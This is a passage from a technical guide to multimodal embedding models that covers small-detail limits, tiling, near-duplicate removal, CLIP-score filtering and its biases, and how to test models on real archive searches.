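Zero-shot classification with two classes has the same form, with the difference between the two description vectors as the weights and b equal to 0. Training instead sets the weights from examples, so they can use information that the descriptions miss. *CLAY* (2026) suggests how much such information there can be. It raised the score for finding pictures of the same action from 45.3% to 68.9% by adjusting the comparison of CLIP vectors to a chosen attribute.

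*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared small classifiers trained on embeddings with large language models that accept images, using nature photographs and tasks such as identifying species, judging an animal's age and counting. The small classifiers kept improving as the number of labelled examples grew, while the language models levelled off early. The embeddings came from CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, and Clipstral's should be usable in the same way. *MIEB* reports results for trained classifiers separately from zero-shot results, and the trained results are more relevant for someone choosing a model to train a classifier on.

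A linear classifier with 1,025 adjustable numbers can overfit. It can perfectly separate almost any 1,025 photos, even if their labels are random, so perfect accuracy on the training photos doesn't show that it will work on new ones. The user should limit the size of the weights, which most software does by default, and measure accuracy on photos kept out of training. If there are several photos of the same part, they should all go in the training set or all in the test set.

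Zero-shot classification is still better when the classes change every week or when examples are scarce, as with a fault that has occurred only twice. Neither method can recover a detail that the embedding has lost.

### V*-classification and the limits of one vector

To measure that loss, Csákány released V*-classification, the benchmark on which every model scored within 10 points of chance on full images. In this zero-shot test, the class depends on a small detail in a large photograph kept at its original resolution. Csákány calls recognizing fine detail an open problem.

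The name probably refers to V* Bench, which *V\** (2023) introduced to test language models that accept images. V* Bench has 191 photographs averaging 2,246 × 1,582 pixels, with 115 questions about an object's attributes, such as colour, and 76 about where one object is relative to another. An attribute question is easy to turn into classes, such as "a red handbag" and "a blue handbag".

With k equally common classes, chance is 1/k. Suppose a model recognises the detail in a share f of the pictures and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then

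f + (1 − f)/k

If accuracy is at most 10 points above chance, f is at most 20% with two classes, 13% with four and 11% with ten. On this simple account, even the best model missed the detail in at least four out of five pictures, whatever the number of classes.

High resolution doesn't solve the problem, as a handbag 60 pixels wide and 60 high in a photograph of V* Bench's average size can illustrate. With 14-pixel patches, the numbers are:

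| Longer side of the image | Patches in the image | Patches on the handbag | Handbag's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 176 | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| 1,036 pixels | 3,848 | 4 | 0.1% |
| 2,246 pixels (original) | 18,080 | 18 | 0.1% |

At 224 pixels, the handbag is a smudge in part of one patch. At the original size it covers 18 patches, plenty to show its colour, but the rest of the street also covers proportionally more patches. If the network averages its tokens, the handbag contributes 0.1% of the result at every size. Suppose a close crop of the handbag scores 0.31 for "red" and 0.27 for "blue". In the full picture, averaging would shrink that gap of 0.04 to about 0.00004, and the softmax would give 50.1% for "red" and 49.9% for "blue".

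Attention can spread the handbag's colour to other tokens before the averaging, but contrastive training does little to encourage this. If the caption is "a busy street market", the handbag doesn't help match the caption to the picture. *FAST-GOAL* (2026) attributes the loss of local detail to short, broad captions. *un²CLIP* (2025) suggests that the training data and the comparison of whole pictures with whole captions may both contribute.

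Larger objects can also make smaller ones harder to detect. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) mapped which parts of a picture CLIP responded to for a given word. When a plane, motorcycle or bus dominated the scene, CLIP's response to "person" appeared in odd places and barely covered the person. These findings are about CLIP, but the V*-classification scores suggest that newer models, including Clipstral, have a similar weakness.

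Running the same test on crops helps show why a model fails. If it gets the colour right on a close crop but wrong on the full image, it can recognise the detail but misses it among everything else in the scene. If it fails on the crop too, cutting up the images won't help. Csákány's near-chance result applies only to full images, so it isn't evidence against using Clipstral on crops.

### What cropping and tiling cost

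When the position of the detail is known, one crop is enough and requires almost no extra computation. Otherwise, software can cut the picture into tiles and embed each one. *Patch-wise Retrieval* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses grids of 1 × 1, 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 tiles. Its finest version adds a 4 × 4 grid, for a total of 30 vectors per picture. The tile that best matches the query determines the picture's score and shows where the match is.

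They tested the method on finding a specific object in a collection, using a photo of the object as the query. They measured mean average precision, which reaches 100% only if all the right pictures rank above all the wrong ones. Tiles raised CLIP's score from 31.6% to 53.4% on the ILIAS benchmark and from 73.8% to 87.6% on the INSTRE benchmark. DINOv2 also improved. The gain may be larger or smaller for text queries, because a photo of an object resembles a tile of the same object more closely than a sentence does.

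Thirty Clipstral vectors per picture take up 123 kilobytes, so a million pictures need 123 GB instead of 4.1 GB, and an exact search takes 30 times as long. Choi and colleagues reduced the storage with product quantization, which replaces blocks of numbers in each vector with short codes. Computation grows less than storage if the model accepts tiles at their own size. Each of the four grids covers the picture once, so such a model processes only about four times as many patches. A model that enlarges every tile to a fixed input size needs 30 full runs.

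*PCLM* (2026) compared local views with enlarging the whole picture, using an unmodified CLIP to locate small objects. Nine local views took 27.67 milliseconds, about the same as the 28.71 milliseconds for enlarging the whole picture from 224 to 448 pixels. The local views scored about 4 points higher on two collections of everyday scenes. On a collection of pet photographs there was no clear difference, but the whole picture did better when it came from the original file at 640 pixels. A pet usually fills much of its photograph, so there is less background to interfere.

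Tiling splits any object that lies on a border between tiles. Using grids of different sizes helps, because the centre of the picture lies on a border in the 2 × 2 and 4 × 4 grids but in the middle of a tile in the 3 × 3 grid. More tiles also mean more chances of a false match. If each irrelevant tile independently has a 1% chance of passing the threshold, a picture with 30 of them has a 26% chance of at least one false match. A threshold that worked for whole pictures will therefore be too low for tiles.

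*V* describes a more selective method, in which a language model guides the search. If the method doesn't find the target with high confidence, it divides the picture, ranks the pieces by how promising they are and repeats the search inside them. This saves work on a single picture, but the choice of pieces depends on the question, so it can't be made in advance for a whole archive. The method fits best on the first few dozen results of a normal search.

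### Ranking manufactured parts by likely defects

In one of its demonstrations, Mistral ranks 100 manufactured parts by how likely they are to be defective. A user could build such a ranking from two descriptions:

defect score = cos(photo, "a damaged metal bracket") − cos(photo, "an intact metal bracket")

An inspector checks the parts with the highest scores first and can stop when time runs out, so there is no need to set a threshold.

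Suppose five of the 100 parts are defective and four of them are among the first ten. The recall is 4/5, or 80%, because the inspector finds four of the five defective parts. The precision is 4/10, or 40%, because four of the ten parts inspected are defective. In a random order, the first ten would contain half a defective part on average, so the ranking is eight times better than chance. But the fifth defective part could be anywhere among the other 90. If its position is random, the inspector will have to check about 45 more parts on average to find it.

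Five defects are also too few to estimate recall reliably, since finding four of them is compatible with a true recall from about 28% to 99%. Precision falls when defects are rarer. In this example, six of the 95 good parts were false alarms. At the same rates, a batch of 10,000 parts with 50 defects would give 40 true alarms and about 630 false ones, a precision of 6%.

Such a ranking should do best with faults that are large in the picture and common in captions, such as a snapped bracket, heavy rust, a missing lid or a part of the wrong colour. It may well miss a hairline crack. In a photo of 2,000 × 2,000 pixels, a crack 200 pixels long and two wide covers one pixel in 10,000. A hole half a millimetre too wide, or seven screws where there should be eight, may be visible but would hardly change the caption. Flaws inside the metal don't appear in the photo.

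Unlike a photo archive, a factory can keep the camera and the part in the same position. An inspector can therefore crop the places where faults usually occur, or compare each tile with the same tile on parts known to be good. With a 4 × 4 grid and five good parts, the comparison needs only 80 reference vectors. A tile that is unusually far from all five of its references may show a fault, even one that nobody has described. A.I.MATICS says its AIM-T1 inspection system needs only three to five good parts to set up checks on electronics, according to Ubergizmo's *Factory AI That Learns From Good Parts, Not Defect Photos* (2026).

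Comparing images with good parts also flags harmless differences, such as a new serial number or a reflection, so each tile position needs its own threshold. Very fine cracks remain hard to detect. Even if the hairline crack lies entirely within one of the 16 tiles, it covers only 0.16% of that tile, so a closer crop or a purpose-built inspection system is probably better.

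## Removing duplicates and curating datasets

Curating a dataset means choosing which pictures to use for training or testing an image model. It includes removing near-duplicates, dropping pictures whose captions don't fit, balancing topics and finding unwanted material. Stored embeddings can help with all of these.

Mistral calls Clipstral ideal for dataset curation. According to Cornelißen, Mistral mentions finding duplicate images and removing images with wrong descriptions. But all 37 benchmarks in Mistral's comparison measure retrieval or classification, so Clipstral's scores are only indirect evidence of how well it works for curation. The curation experiments below used older models, mostly versions of CLIP.

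### Copies and lookalikes

Exact copies are easy to find without a model. A checksum such as SHA-256 is a short code computed from a file, and identical files always have the same checksum. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) reports that the makers of the MINT-1T dataset removed exact copies this way. However, saving a JPEG again changes its checksum, even if nobody can see the difference.

*SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes several kinds of similarity that checksums miss. Perceptual duplicates look identical to a person. Semantic duplicates usually come from the same original but have different margins, crops or colours. Semantically redundant pictures, such as photos of two golden retrievers in two parks, are separate photographs with much the same information. Cosine similarity has no natural break between these kinds, so the user has to choose a similarity threshold.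 For example, a picture agency would keep both retriever photos, but someone training a model might need only one.

### Clustering before comparing

Ten million pictures form about 50 trillion pairs. SemDeDup avoids most of the comparisons by clustering first:

1. Embed every picture.
2. Sort the vectors into clusters with k-means. This method assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats.
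3. Compute the cosine of every pair within each cluster.
4. Treat pairs above a threshold as duplicates, keep one picture from each group of duplicates and remove the rest.

With 10,000 equal clusters, each has 1,000 pictures and about 500,000 pairs. That makes 5 billion pairs in total, a ten-thousandth of the original number.

Clustering then takes more computation than comparing the pairs within clusters. Each round of k-means compares ten million vectors with 10,000 centres, which is 100 billion comparisons. At 250 billion multiplications a second, ten rounds plus the 5 billion pairs would take a little over an hour, compared with more than two days for all 50 trillion pairs.

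More clusters save time only up to a point. For 440 million pictures from the web collection LAION, Abbas and colleagues needed 164 GPU-hours with 10,000 clusters, 101 with 25,000 and 110 with 50,000.

Real clusters also vary widely in size. A single cluster of a million pictures has 500 billion pairs, a hundred times as many as all 10,000 equal clusters together. In LAION, the team found a cluster with about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag and another with about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon. In web text, *CuraWeb* (2026) reports clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of documents, with duplication rates as high as 99.96%. Removing exact copies by checksum first can shrink such clusters with little computation.

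Clustering can also split up near-duplicates. Two exact copies have the same vector and land in the same cluster, but a picture and its cropped version may land in different clusters, and then the algorithm never compares them. Running k-means again from different starting centres moves the cluster borders and catches many of these pairs. An archive with a nearest-neighbour index can instead use it to look up each picture's neighbours.

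Abbas and colleagues trained CLIP models on the 440 million pairs before and after deduplication. The model trained on all the pairs scored 68.7% on ImageNet. Models trained on the deduplicated half scored 68.3% with half the training steps and 69.2% with three quarters of them. Deduplication added about 1% to the compute needed for full training.

Results on individual tests varied much more. After the team removed 37% of the data, accuracy rose by 15.3 points on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but fell by 6.4 points on RESISC45, a set of aerial photographs. Someone training a model for a specialized task should therefore check how removing data affects accuracy on that task.

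The choice of embedding model seems to matter less. The team made two subsets of LAION, each 40% of its original size, one using embeddings from a CLIP model trained on LAION and the other using embeddings from OpenAI's CLIP. Models trained on these subsets scored 66.9% and 67.0% on ImageNet. This is good reason to expect Clipstral's embeddings to work too, although the comparison covered only two versions of CLIP.

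Developers have since used the method for other kinds of data. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes how Nvidia sorted video embeddings into 10,000 clusters and removed about 30% of the training data for its Cosmos video models. The team kept the highest-resolution video from each group of duplicates. Nvidia also provides software that applies the same steps to text.

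### Setting the similarity threshold

*CuraWeb* describes a fixed threshold, such as 0.95, as typical for text, but a number chosen for another model may not suit Clipstral.

Abbas and colleagues chose their threshold by trying values on 10% of the clusters until the desired share of the data remained. *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (2024) took the same approach and kept 63% of one dataset and 80% of another. This makes sense for training data, where the budget may determine the size, but it is dangerous for an archive, because the target size doesn't depend on how many pictures are copies. Removing half of the LAION pictures required lowering the threshold to about 0.88, where many pairs are merely similar.

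The right threshold for training data may also depend on the model being trained. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) found that, for more capable language models, documents with the same meaning but different wording have the same effect on training as exact copies. More capable models may therefore need stricter deduplication, though the paper covered only text.

An archive owner can set the threshold by looking at pairs. The software sorts pairs into narrow bands of similarity, and a person inspects perhaps 100 random pairs from each band. The results might look like this invented example:

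| Cosine | Pairs in the archive | Duplicates among 100 inspected | Estimated duplicates | Estimated false matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 to 1.00 | 50,000 | 99 | 49,500 | 500 |
| 0.96 to 0.98 | 20,000 | 90 | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.94 to 0.96 | 30,000 | 50 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| 0.92 to 0.94 | 80,000 | 10 | 8,000 | 72,000 |

A threshold of 0.96 would catch 67,500 duplicate pairs with 2,500 false matches. Lowering it to 0.94 would add 15,000 of each. Lowering it again to 0.92 would add only 8,000 duplicates but 72,000 false matches. The software could delete automatically above 0.98 and send pairs between 0.94 and 0.98 to a person.

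Some false matches score too high for any threshold to exclude them. Suppose a shop photographs two different watches on the same wooden table, and each picture's embedding is an average of 95% table and 5% watch. If the vectors for the table and the two watches all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the cosine between the pictures is

0.95² / (0.95² + 0.05²) = 0.997

Even if each watch made up 20% of the average, the cosine would be 0.94. A real network doesn't simply average its input, but the risk is serious for Clipstral because every model that Csákány tested scored near chance on small details. The shop could crop the pictures to the product before embedding them, or refuse to merge pictures with different product numbers.

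Chains of similar pictures cause another kind of error. If a camera pans slowly across a room, each frame may have a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the next, although the first and last frames show different walls. Software that merges all linked pairs into one group and keeps one picture per group would keep a single frame of the whole room. It is safer to delete a picture only if it is similar enough to the one being kept.

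SemDeDup compares only the images, so if a photo appears once with a German caption and once with a Thai caption, it may delete the Thai caption along with the extra copy. A multilingual dataset should keep one copy of the photo and all its useful captions.

Near-duplicates do the most harm when one copy is in the training data and the other is in the test data. To avoid this, *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco et al., 2023) checked 16.8 billion web images against its test sets and flagged about 3% as near-duplicates. It used a model built to find copies, which may suit this job better than a general embedding model.

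### Dropping captions that don't fit

Web captions often describe their images poorly. The text attached to a photo of a kitchen may be "IMG_2041" or "free shipping". An embedding model can find these mismatches by computing the cosine between each image's embedding and its caption's embedding. This cosine is usually called the CLIP score, and a filter keeps only the pairs with the highest scores.

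Gadre and colleagues designed DataComp to test such filters. It fixes the model, training code and computing budget and lets participants choose the data, whereas most machine learning contests fix the data and let participants change the model. At the largest scale, participants choose from 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web. The organisers' code then trains a CLIP model on the chosen pairs and tests it on 38 datasets. Every model processes 12.8 billion samples, so one trained on 1.4 billion pairs goes through them about nine times.

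| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Retrieval | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 56.9% | 62.1% |
| English captions with a CLIP score above 0.28 | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 62.0% | 63.6% |
| Highest 30% of CLIP scores | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 58.8% | 65.0% |
| Highest 30%, and similar to ImageNet pictures | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 60.8% | 66.3% |

Filtering by CLIP score alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 4.1 points while discarding 70% of the data. The ImageNet score in the last row is partly due to its filter, which chose pictures that resembled ImageNet's training examples. The English-only filter did best on retrieval.

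Filtering can also be too strict. At DataComp's smallest scale, with 12.8 million pairs, the combined filter left only 1.4 million. The model trained on those pairs had an average score of 14.4%, compared with 17.3% when the data was filtered by CLIP score alone.

Gadre and colleagues needed a similarity cutoff of 0.281 with a smaller CLIP model and 0.243 with a larger one to keep the highest-scoring 30% of image-text pairs. Because the cutoff varies by model, a Clipstral user should choose the share to keep, or inspect pairs near several cutoffs, instead of copying either number.

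Later filters use models trained to select data. *HyperCLIP* (2024) describes data filtering networks, which are CLIP models trained on high-quality pairs to find more of them. The initial training set for one such network had 357 million pairs checked by people. In June 2025, DatologyAI's *CLIP Gets a Data Upgrade* reported that better curation alone let a small CLIP model match Google's SigLIP 2 with a fraction of the training budget. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in the result.

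Clipstral's first place in retrieval is not enough reason to replace an existing filter with it, because a better search model doesn't always make a better filter. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Fang and colleagues in which filtering with a more accurate CLIP model did not always produce a better final model. Clipstral's weakness with small details also suggests that it will detect a kitchen labelled "a mountain lake" more reliably than a street scene whose caption gives the wrong colour for a handbag.

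### Whose pictures a filter removes

A filter can only give high scores to captions that its model can interpret. Hong and colleagues applied the 30% CLIP filter to DataComp's smallest pool and compared the share of pairs it kept from each group.

In a sample of 100,000 pairs, 35.5% had English captions, and the filter kept 48% of those. Since it kept 30% of all pairs, it must have kept about 20% of those with other captions, raising the English share to about 57%. Spanish, Dutch, French and German were among the languages with the next highest pass rates. Pairs from non-Western web addresses passed less often than pairs from Western ones. This gap narrowed when the team looked only at English text, so language explains part of it.

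The filter also changed which people appeared. Among about 11,000 pictures with a single face, Amazon's face-analysis software labelled 42% more as male than as female. After filtering, the difference was 64%. The filter was especially likely to remove pictures of older women and younger men. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed much less often than captions with other identity words.

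The pattern did not always favour the majority. When the team grouped faces by similarity to a reference set, pictures in the White group passed less often than those in the Latino and Black groups, and those in the Asian group passed least often.

Software guessed these labels, and some groups may appear more often on websites with poor captions. The audit therefore doesn't prove that CLIP scores a picture lower because of the person in it. But whatever the cause, models trained on the filtered data learn from fewer pictures of those groups.

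Newer filters don't necessarily fix this. In the *HyperCLIP* experiments, the team removed all non-English captions before applying the filtering network. Ghosh (2026), in *Concept Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language Image Pretraining*, warns that filters which judge pairs one by one can pass a model's biases into the dataset, and proposes discarding nothing in advance and controlling the mix of concepts during training. This should help with concepts that a filter would make rare, but the system still has to identify the concepts in each pair.

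A multilingual model should help with the language problem. *PaMuk-Bench* (2026) compared the original CLIP with a version that has a multilingual text network. The scores below are the average share of correct images among the first ten search results:

| Language | CLIP | CLIP with multilingual text network |
|---|---|---|
| English | 17.7% | 20.6% |
| French | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| Danish | 1.3% | 15.9% |
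| Arabic | 0.1% | 13.0% |

The original CLIP almost never finds the right picture for an Arabic caption, so its CLIP score is nearly useless for judging whether an Arabic caption fits a picture. The multilingual version is much better at judging Arabic captions, though still not as good as it is with English ones.

A single filtering cutoff may not suit every language, even though Clipstral also learned from captions in many languages and its retrieval scores for English and other languages are close. Retrieval compares pictures for one caption at a time, while a filter compares similarity scores across captions. If right and wrong captions typically scored 0.30 and 0.15 in German but 0.22 and 0.07 in Thai, retrieval could be equally good in both languages, yet a cutoff of 0.25 would keep most correct German captions and delete most correct Thai ones.

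Mistral's published scores don't rule this out. XM3600, which has captions in 36 languages, would be a good test. If the average score of the correct captions differs much between languages, the filter needs a separate cutoff for each language. Keeping the top 30% in every language is simple but assumes that captions are equally good in all of them. Labelling a few hundred pairs per language and using them to choose each cutoff takes more work but avoids that assumption.

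The same check is useful for groups of people. Before deleting anything, the user can compare the groups' pass rates on a labelled sample and inspect rejected pairs from groups with low rates. Multilingual training alone is no reason to expect the gaps by age, gender or sexual orientation to disappear.

### Balancing topics by cluster

The clusters from deduplication also show what a collection contains. If a million pictures form 1,000 clusters, the average cluster has 1,000 pictures. One cluster might have 60,000, and opening 20 of them may show that nearly all are pictures of shoes on a white background.

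The simplest way to reduce such a topic is to cap every cluster, for example at 2,000 pictures. A gentler method keeps a number of pictures proportional to the square root of the cluster's size. A cluster of 40,000 pictures is 100 times as large as one of 400, but their square roots are 200 and 20, so the larger topic would be only ten times as common.

Duplicates should be removed before images are selected from clusters. Otherwise, a cluster of 318,000 error icons looks like a popular topic, and a random sample of 2,000 pictures from it would contain only error icons. *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets* likewise removes duplicates before pruning clusters by complexity.

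An over-represented topic can be spread across many clusters of ordinary size, because k-means often puts several centres where vectors are dense. Half a million images of shoes, for example, may fill 400 clusters. The centres of these clusters will be close together, so the user can find them by comparing centres and merge the clusters before applying a cap.

The modality gap can also make embeddings cluster by input type instead of topic, as Muthukumar, Kotamreddy and colleagues describe in *Multimodal Data Curation Through Ranked Retrieval*. Clustering images, videos and texts separately is therefore safer.

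Equal numbers of each concept aren't always best. Ghosh argues that the right mix depends on what the model is for. Balancing a test set can also make the overall score misleading. If a shop's pictures are 90% shoes and 10% hats, and a model is right on 90% of shoes and 60% of hats, its accuracy in the shop is 87%. A test set with equal numbers of each would give 75%. The balanced set is better for finding weaknesses, but the overall score should be weighted to match the real mix.

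### Finding unwanted items from one example

When someone finds one unwanted picture, such as a screenshot with a customer's address, they can use its embedding to search for similar ones. A person checks the top results, and every confirmed match becomes a new query. This extends the search beyond close copies, because a screenshot from a phone may lead to one from a tablet that the first query missed.

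With a few dozen confirmed examples and some harmless lookalikes, the user can train a small classifier on the embeddings and apply it to the whole archive. Gadre and colleagues trained a classifier on CLIP embeddings to find explicit images and used another tool for unsafe text. The two filters together removed about 19% of DataComp's image-text pairs. Hong and colleagues found that the remaining data still included many images from websites with sexually explicit material.

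A search that finds nothing new doesn't show that the collection is clean. A random sample gives a better estimate of how many unwanted pictures remain. If a person checks 300 random pictures and finds no unwanted ones, the true share could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level, or 10,000 pictures in a million. To show that the share is below one in 10,000, they would have to check about 30,000 random pictures and find no unwanted ones.

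Matching against lists of file codes suits known illegal images better than browsing similar pictures does. Hong and colleagues recount that the researcher Thiel used such matching, along with other methods, to identify thousands of child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, which was taken offline in December 2023.

The same kind of search can show what a dataset lacks. The Cosmos team reused its video embeddings to build a search engine for its training data that accepts text or video queries. If a robot fails at opening drawers, for instance, its developers can search with a clip of a drawer opening and see whether the dataset has thousands of similar clips or almost none.

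## Choosing a model and testing it on your own data

The first step is to rule out models that don't accept the right kinds of input in the right languages, or whose licence doesn't allow the intended use. This usually leaves two or three candidates. Published scores aren't a reliable way to choose between them, because no benchmark has the same pictures and queries as a particular archive. The last step is therefore to test the candidates on real searches.

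### Dual encoders and embedders built on language models

Clipstral, Meta's PE-Core and MetaCLIP 2, and Google's SigLIP 2 are all dual encoders, with separate networks for pictures and text.

Qwen3-VL-Embedding uses a language model for both images and text. A vision network turns the image into tokens, which enter the language model in the same sequence as any words. A user can therefore put a photo of a red chair and the words "the same chair in blue" into one query, and the attention layers can connect "blue" with the chair. Hugging Face shows how to pass text and an image to the smaller Qwen model as a single input.

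The drawback is that the language model has to process every picture in the archive. The vectors also depend on the instruction, as they do with EmbeddingGemma 2. Clipstral and the other dual encoders here need no instruction, which leaves one less setting to get wrong.

Mistral's comparison does not include jina-embeddings-v5-omni, a newer model of the language-model type that the Berlin company Jina AI released in May 2026. It comes in two sizes, of roughly 1 and 1.6 billion parameters, and accepts text, images, video, audio and PDF files. Hönicke, Günther and colleagues (2026) explain in *jina-embeddings-v5-omni* that they kept an existing text embedding model, vision network and audio network fixed, and trained only the small layers that connect them, which hold 0.35% of the parameters.

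The text model didn't change, so it still gives every text exactly the same vector as before. The method seems to work less well for video. Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-omni* (2026) reports a video retrieval score of 27.8 for the larger version, compared with 58.7 for the best of the bigger open models in its tests. The company's explanation is that understanding events over time benefits more from training the whole model. These scores can't be meaningfully compared with Clipstral's 64.0%, because Mistral used different benchmarks.

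Jina's model also comes in four variants, for retrieval, text matching, classification and clustering. Each has its own connecting layers, so an archive used for both search and classification may need two sets of vectors.

Dual encoders are weak when both the query and the stored items are text. Koukounas, Mastrapas and colleagues (2025), in *jina-clip-v2*, call CLIP models "woefully inadequate" for this and attribute the problem to training on short captions that contain little information. Clipstral handles longer text than CLIP, but all of Mistral's 37 benchmarks involve images or video, so they don't measure how well it matches text with text. A newspaper that mainly searches its articles should also test a text embedding model.

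### Matching the model to the job

A reasonable starting list looks like this:

| Main need | Test first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sorting and duplicate removal in one archive | Clipstral | One vector per item serves all three |
| Queries that combine a picture with words | Qwen3-VL-Embedding | Both enter the same network |
| Very little memory | EmbeddingGemma 2 | 0.44 billion parameters |
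| Sorting still images with English descriptions | PE-Core | Its large version scored highest, and its 0.67-billion version nearly matched Clipstral |
| Short queries in many languages | Clipstral, MetaCLIP 2, SigLIP 2 | All three learned from multilingual captions |
| Sound as well as pictures | jina-embeddings-v5-omni | Accepts audio, but has a non-commercial licence |

Most CLIP-style models accept too little text for catalogue entries or long descriptions, but Clipstral and the Qwen models accept enough. Jina's two models accept 32,768 and 8,192 tokens.

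The amount of text that fits within a token limit can vary greatly between languages. In *SEA-CLIP-Tiny*, Habibi, Firdaus and colleagues (2026) compared two tokenizers on captions in seven Southeast Asian languages. CLIP's tokenizer needed an average of 60.4 tokens per caption, while the one they used with MetaCLIP 2 needed 20.0. With CLIP's tokenizer, 95.2% of the Burmese captions and 38.9% of the Vietnamese ones were too long and were cut short. With the other tokenizer, at most 0.8% of captions in any language were cut short. A model can therefore drop the end of almost every Burmese caption without giving an error message.

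The model with the best average across languages can also be the wrong choice for a particular language. Habibi and colleagues trained a small model for Southeast Asia that beat Apple's MobileCLIP2 by 12.1 points in average recall@10. The gains were largest in Thai, Burmese, Malay and Vietnamese, but MobileCLIP2 was still better in several other languages, so a Javanese archive couldn't use the average to choose between the two.

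### Licences

Clipstral's model page lists an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Jina AI released the open-weight jina-embeddings-v5-omni under CC BY-NC 4.0, which forbids commercial use, so a shop that wants to run that model on its own servers would need separate permission. Jina also offers the model through its API and through Elasticsearch, and the shop would have to check the terms of those services.

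For the other models, the licence to check is the one on the download page of the exact version, because a company may release two models, or two sizes of one model, under different terms. The code and the weights can also have different licences. It is best to save a copy of the licence with the weights, so that anyone can later check which terms applied.

### Scanned documents and sound

A scanned invoice is a hard case for Clipstral, because the useful information is small print and Mistral doesn't intend the model for documents.

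One solution is to turn the page into text and search that. Mistral sells a model for this, OCR 4, which reads 170 languages, marks where each piece of text was on the page, and can run on a customer's own machines. Text search is very good at finding an invoice number but less useful for a chart, where the meaning is in the shape of a line.

The other solution is an embedding model whose training data included document pages. Koukounas and colleagues added PDFs, scientific graphs and infographics to the training data of jina-clip-v2, a dual encoder, and raised the image size in steps from 224 to 512 pixels. The model scored 35% higher than its predecessor on ViDoRe, a benchmark for finding document pages. They changed the data and the resolution together, so we can't tell from this result how much each contributed.

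On a later version of this test, Jina AI reports a score of 79.25 for both sizes of jina-embeddings-v5-omni. The smaller one uses 0.31 billion parameters for text and images. Nvidia's Omni-Embed-Nemotron-3B scored 85.64 but is much larger.

*ModernVBERT-embed* belongs to a family of small models with 250 million parameters, two of which are tuned for finding document pages. One stores a single vector per page. The other, ColModernVBERT, stores many and uses late interaction, which finds the best match for each word of the query and adds up the scores. This preserves more detail but takes more space. A page with 1,000 vectors of 128 numbers at two bytes each would need 256 kilobytes, about 60 times as much as one Clipstral vector.

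Clipstral doesn't process a video's soundtrack. A transcription program can turn speech into timestamped text for ordinary text search. To find sounds other than speech, like breaking glass or a barking dog, users need a model that embeds sound, such as Jina's, MBZUAI's 0.9-billion-parameter model, or one of the larger models with audio input that Hugging Face lists. A system can also use Clipstral for the picture and another model for the sound, then merge the two ranked lists.

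### What public benchmarks add

MIEB, the large benchmark of image embedding models, covers some uses that Mistral's tests leave out, such as clustering, where a model should put pictures of the same kind close together. The larger Jina model scores 86.0 on MIEB's clustering tasks, the highest in Jina's comparison. Clustering scores are more relevant than retrieval scores to someone who wants to balance the topics in a dataset. Jina AI also uses MMTEB to test text, MMEB-Video for video and MAEB for audio.

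The score for the closest task is usually more useful than the overall average. *See the Answer, Learn to Embed* (2026) lists results on 18 video tasks for two models with 2 billion parameters each, GME and VLM2Vec-V2:

| Tasks | GME | VLM2Vec-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 33.9 | 34.9 |
| Classification (5) | 34.9 | 39.3 |
| Questions about videos (5) | 42.0 | 34.3 |
| Finding videos (5) | 25.6 | 28.8 |
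| Finding moments in a video (3) | 32.4 | 38.5 |

The average scores of GME and VLM2Vec-V2 are only one point apart, but GME leads by 7.7 points on questions and trails by 6.1 on finding moments. The gaps on individual datasets are even larger. On NExT-QA, a set of questions about videos, GME scores 39.5 and VLM2Vec-V2 scores 20.9. On SSv2, which has clips of people handling objects, GME scores 29.9 and VLM2Vec-V2 scores 42.8.

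Users can also check an installation by running the model on a public benchmark with a published score before testing it on private data. If the result is ten points too low, the likely cause is a mistake in preparing the images or a missing instruction. In a private test, the same error would have looked like a weakness in the model.

### Building a test from real searches

If the archive already has a search tool, its log is the best source of queries. A random sample of all searches, including repeats, gives common queries the weight they have in practice. But the log is biased toward short queries like "bridge night", because people who have used keyword search for years found that full sentences never worked. It is worth asking some of them to write down what they were looking for, and testing those descriptions as a separate group.

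If there is no query log, future users can write queries from memory or from their current work. They shouldn't look at the pictures while writing, because they would then describe what is visible, as a caption writer does, and make the test too easy.

The next steps are:

1. Set aside about 50 queries for choosing each model's image size, instruction and other settings. Don't use them again.
2. Embed the same files with every model, and use exact search, so that errors from an index don't count against a model.
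3. Run every remaining query through every model and save the first few results.
4. Merge the results for each query, remove repeats and model names, and shuffle them.
5. Have a person who knows the archive mark each result as right or wrong.
6. Only then match the marks to the models and compute the scores.

Hiding the model names matters because many results are borderline, such as a picture of a moped returned for "motorcycle". Someone who hopes the new model will win may accept it from one model and reject it from another without noticing. A written rule helps, and so does having two people mark the same 50 queries. If they disagree on one result in five, the rule is too vague for the test to reveal a gap of a few points between models.

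If someone adds another model later, it may return good pictures that nobody has marked. Counting those as wrong would make its score too low, so a person has to mark them too, again without knowing which model returned them.

A random sample of queries contains few hard cases, so the test should include a separate group of them. These can include queries containing the word "without", pairs of queries with the roles reversed, small objects, night pictures and lookalike products. A few queries should be for things that the archive doesn't contain, to check whether their best scores are clearly lower than those of successful searches. The results for hard cases should be kept out of the main average, because they would have too much influence on it if they made up half the test but only 2% of real searches.

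Each language needs its own queries too, preferably written by native speakers. Habibi and colleagues warn that machine translation can introduce errors into tests for languages with little data. A translated query may also be one that no speaker would type. Native speakers who judged search results for their study rated the regional model about level with MobileCLIP2 overall but preferred it in Thai and Javanese.

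### How many queries a test needs

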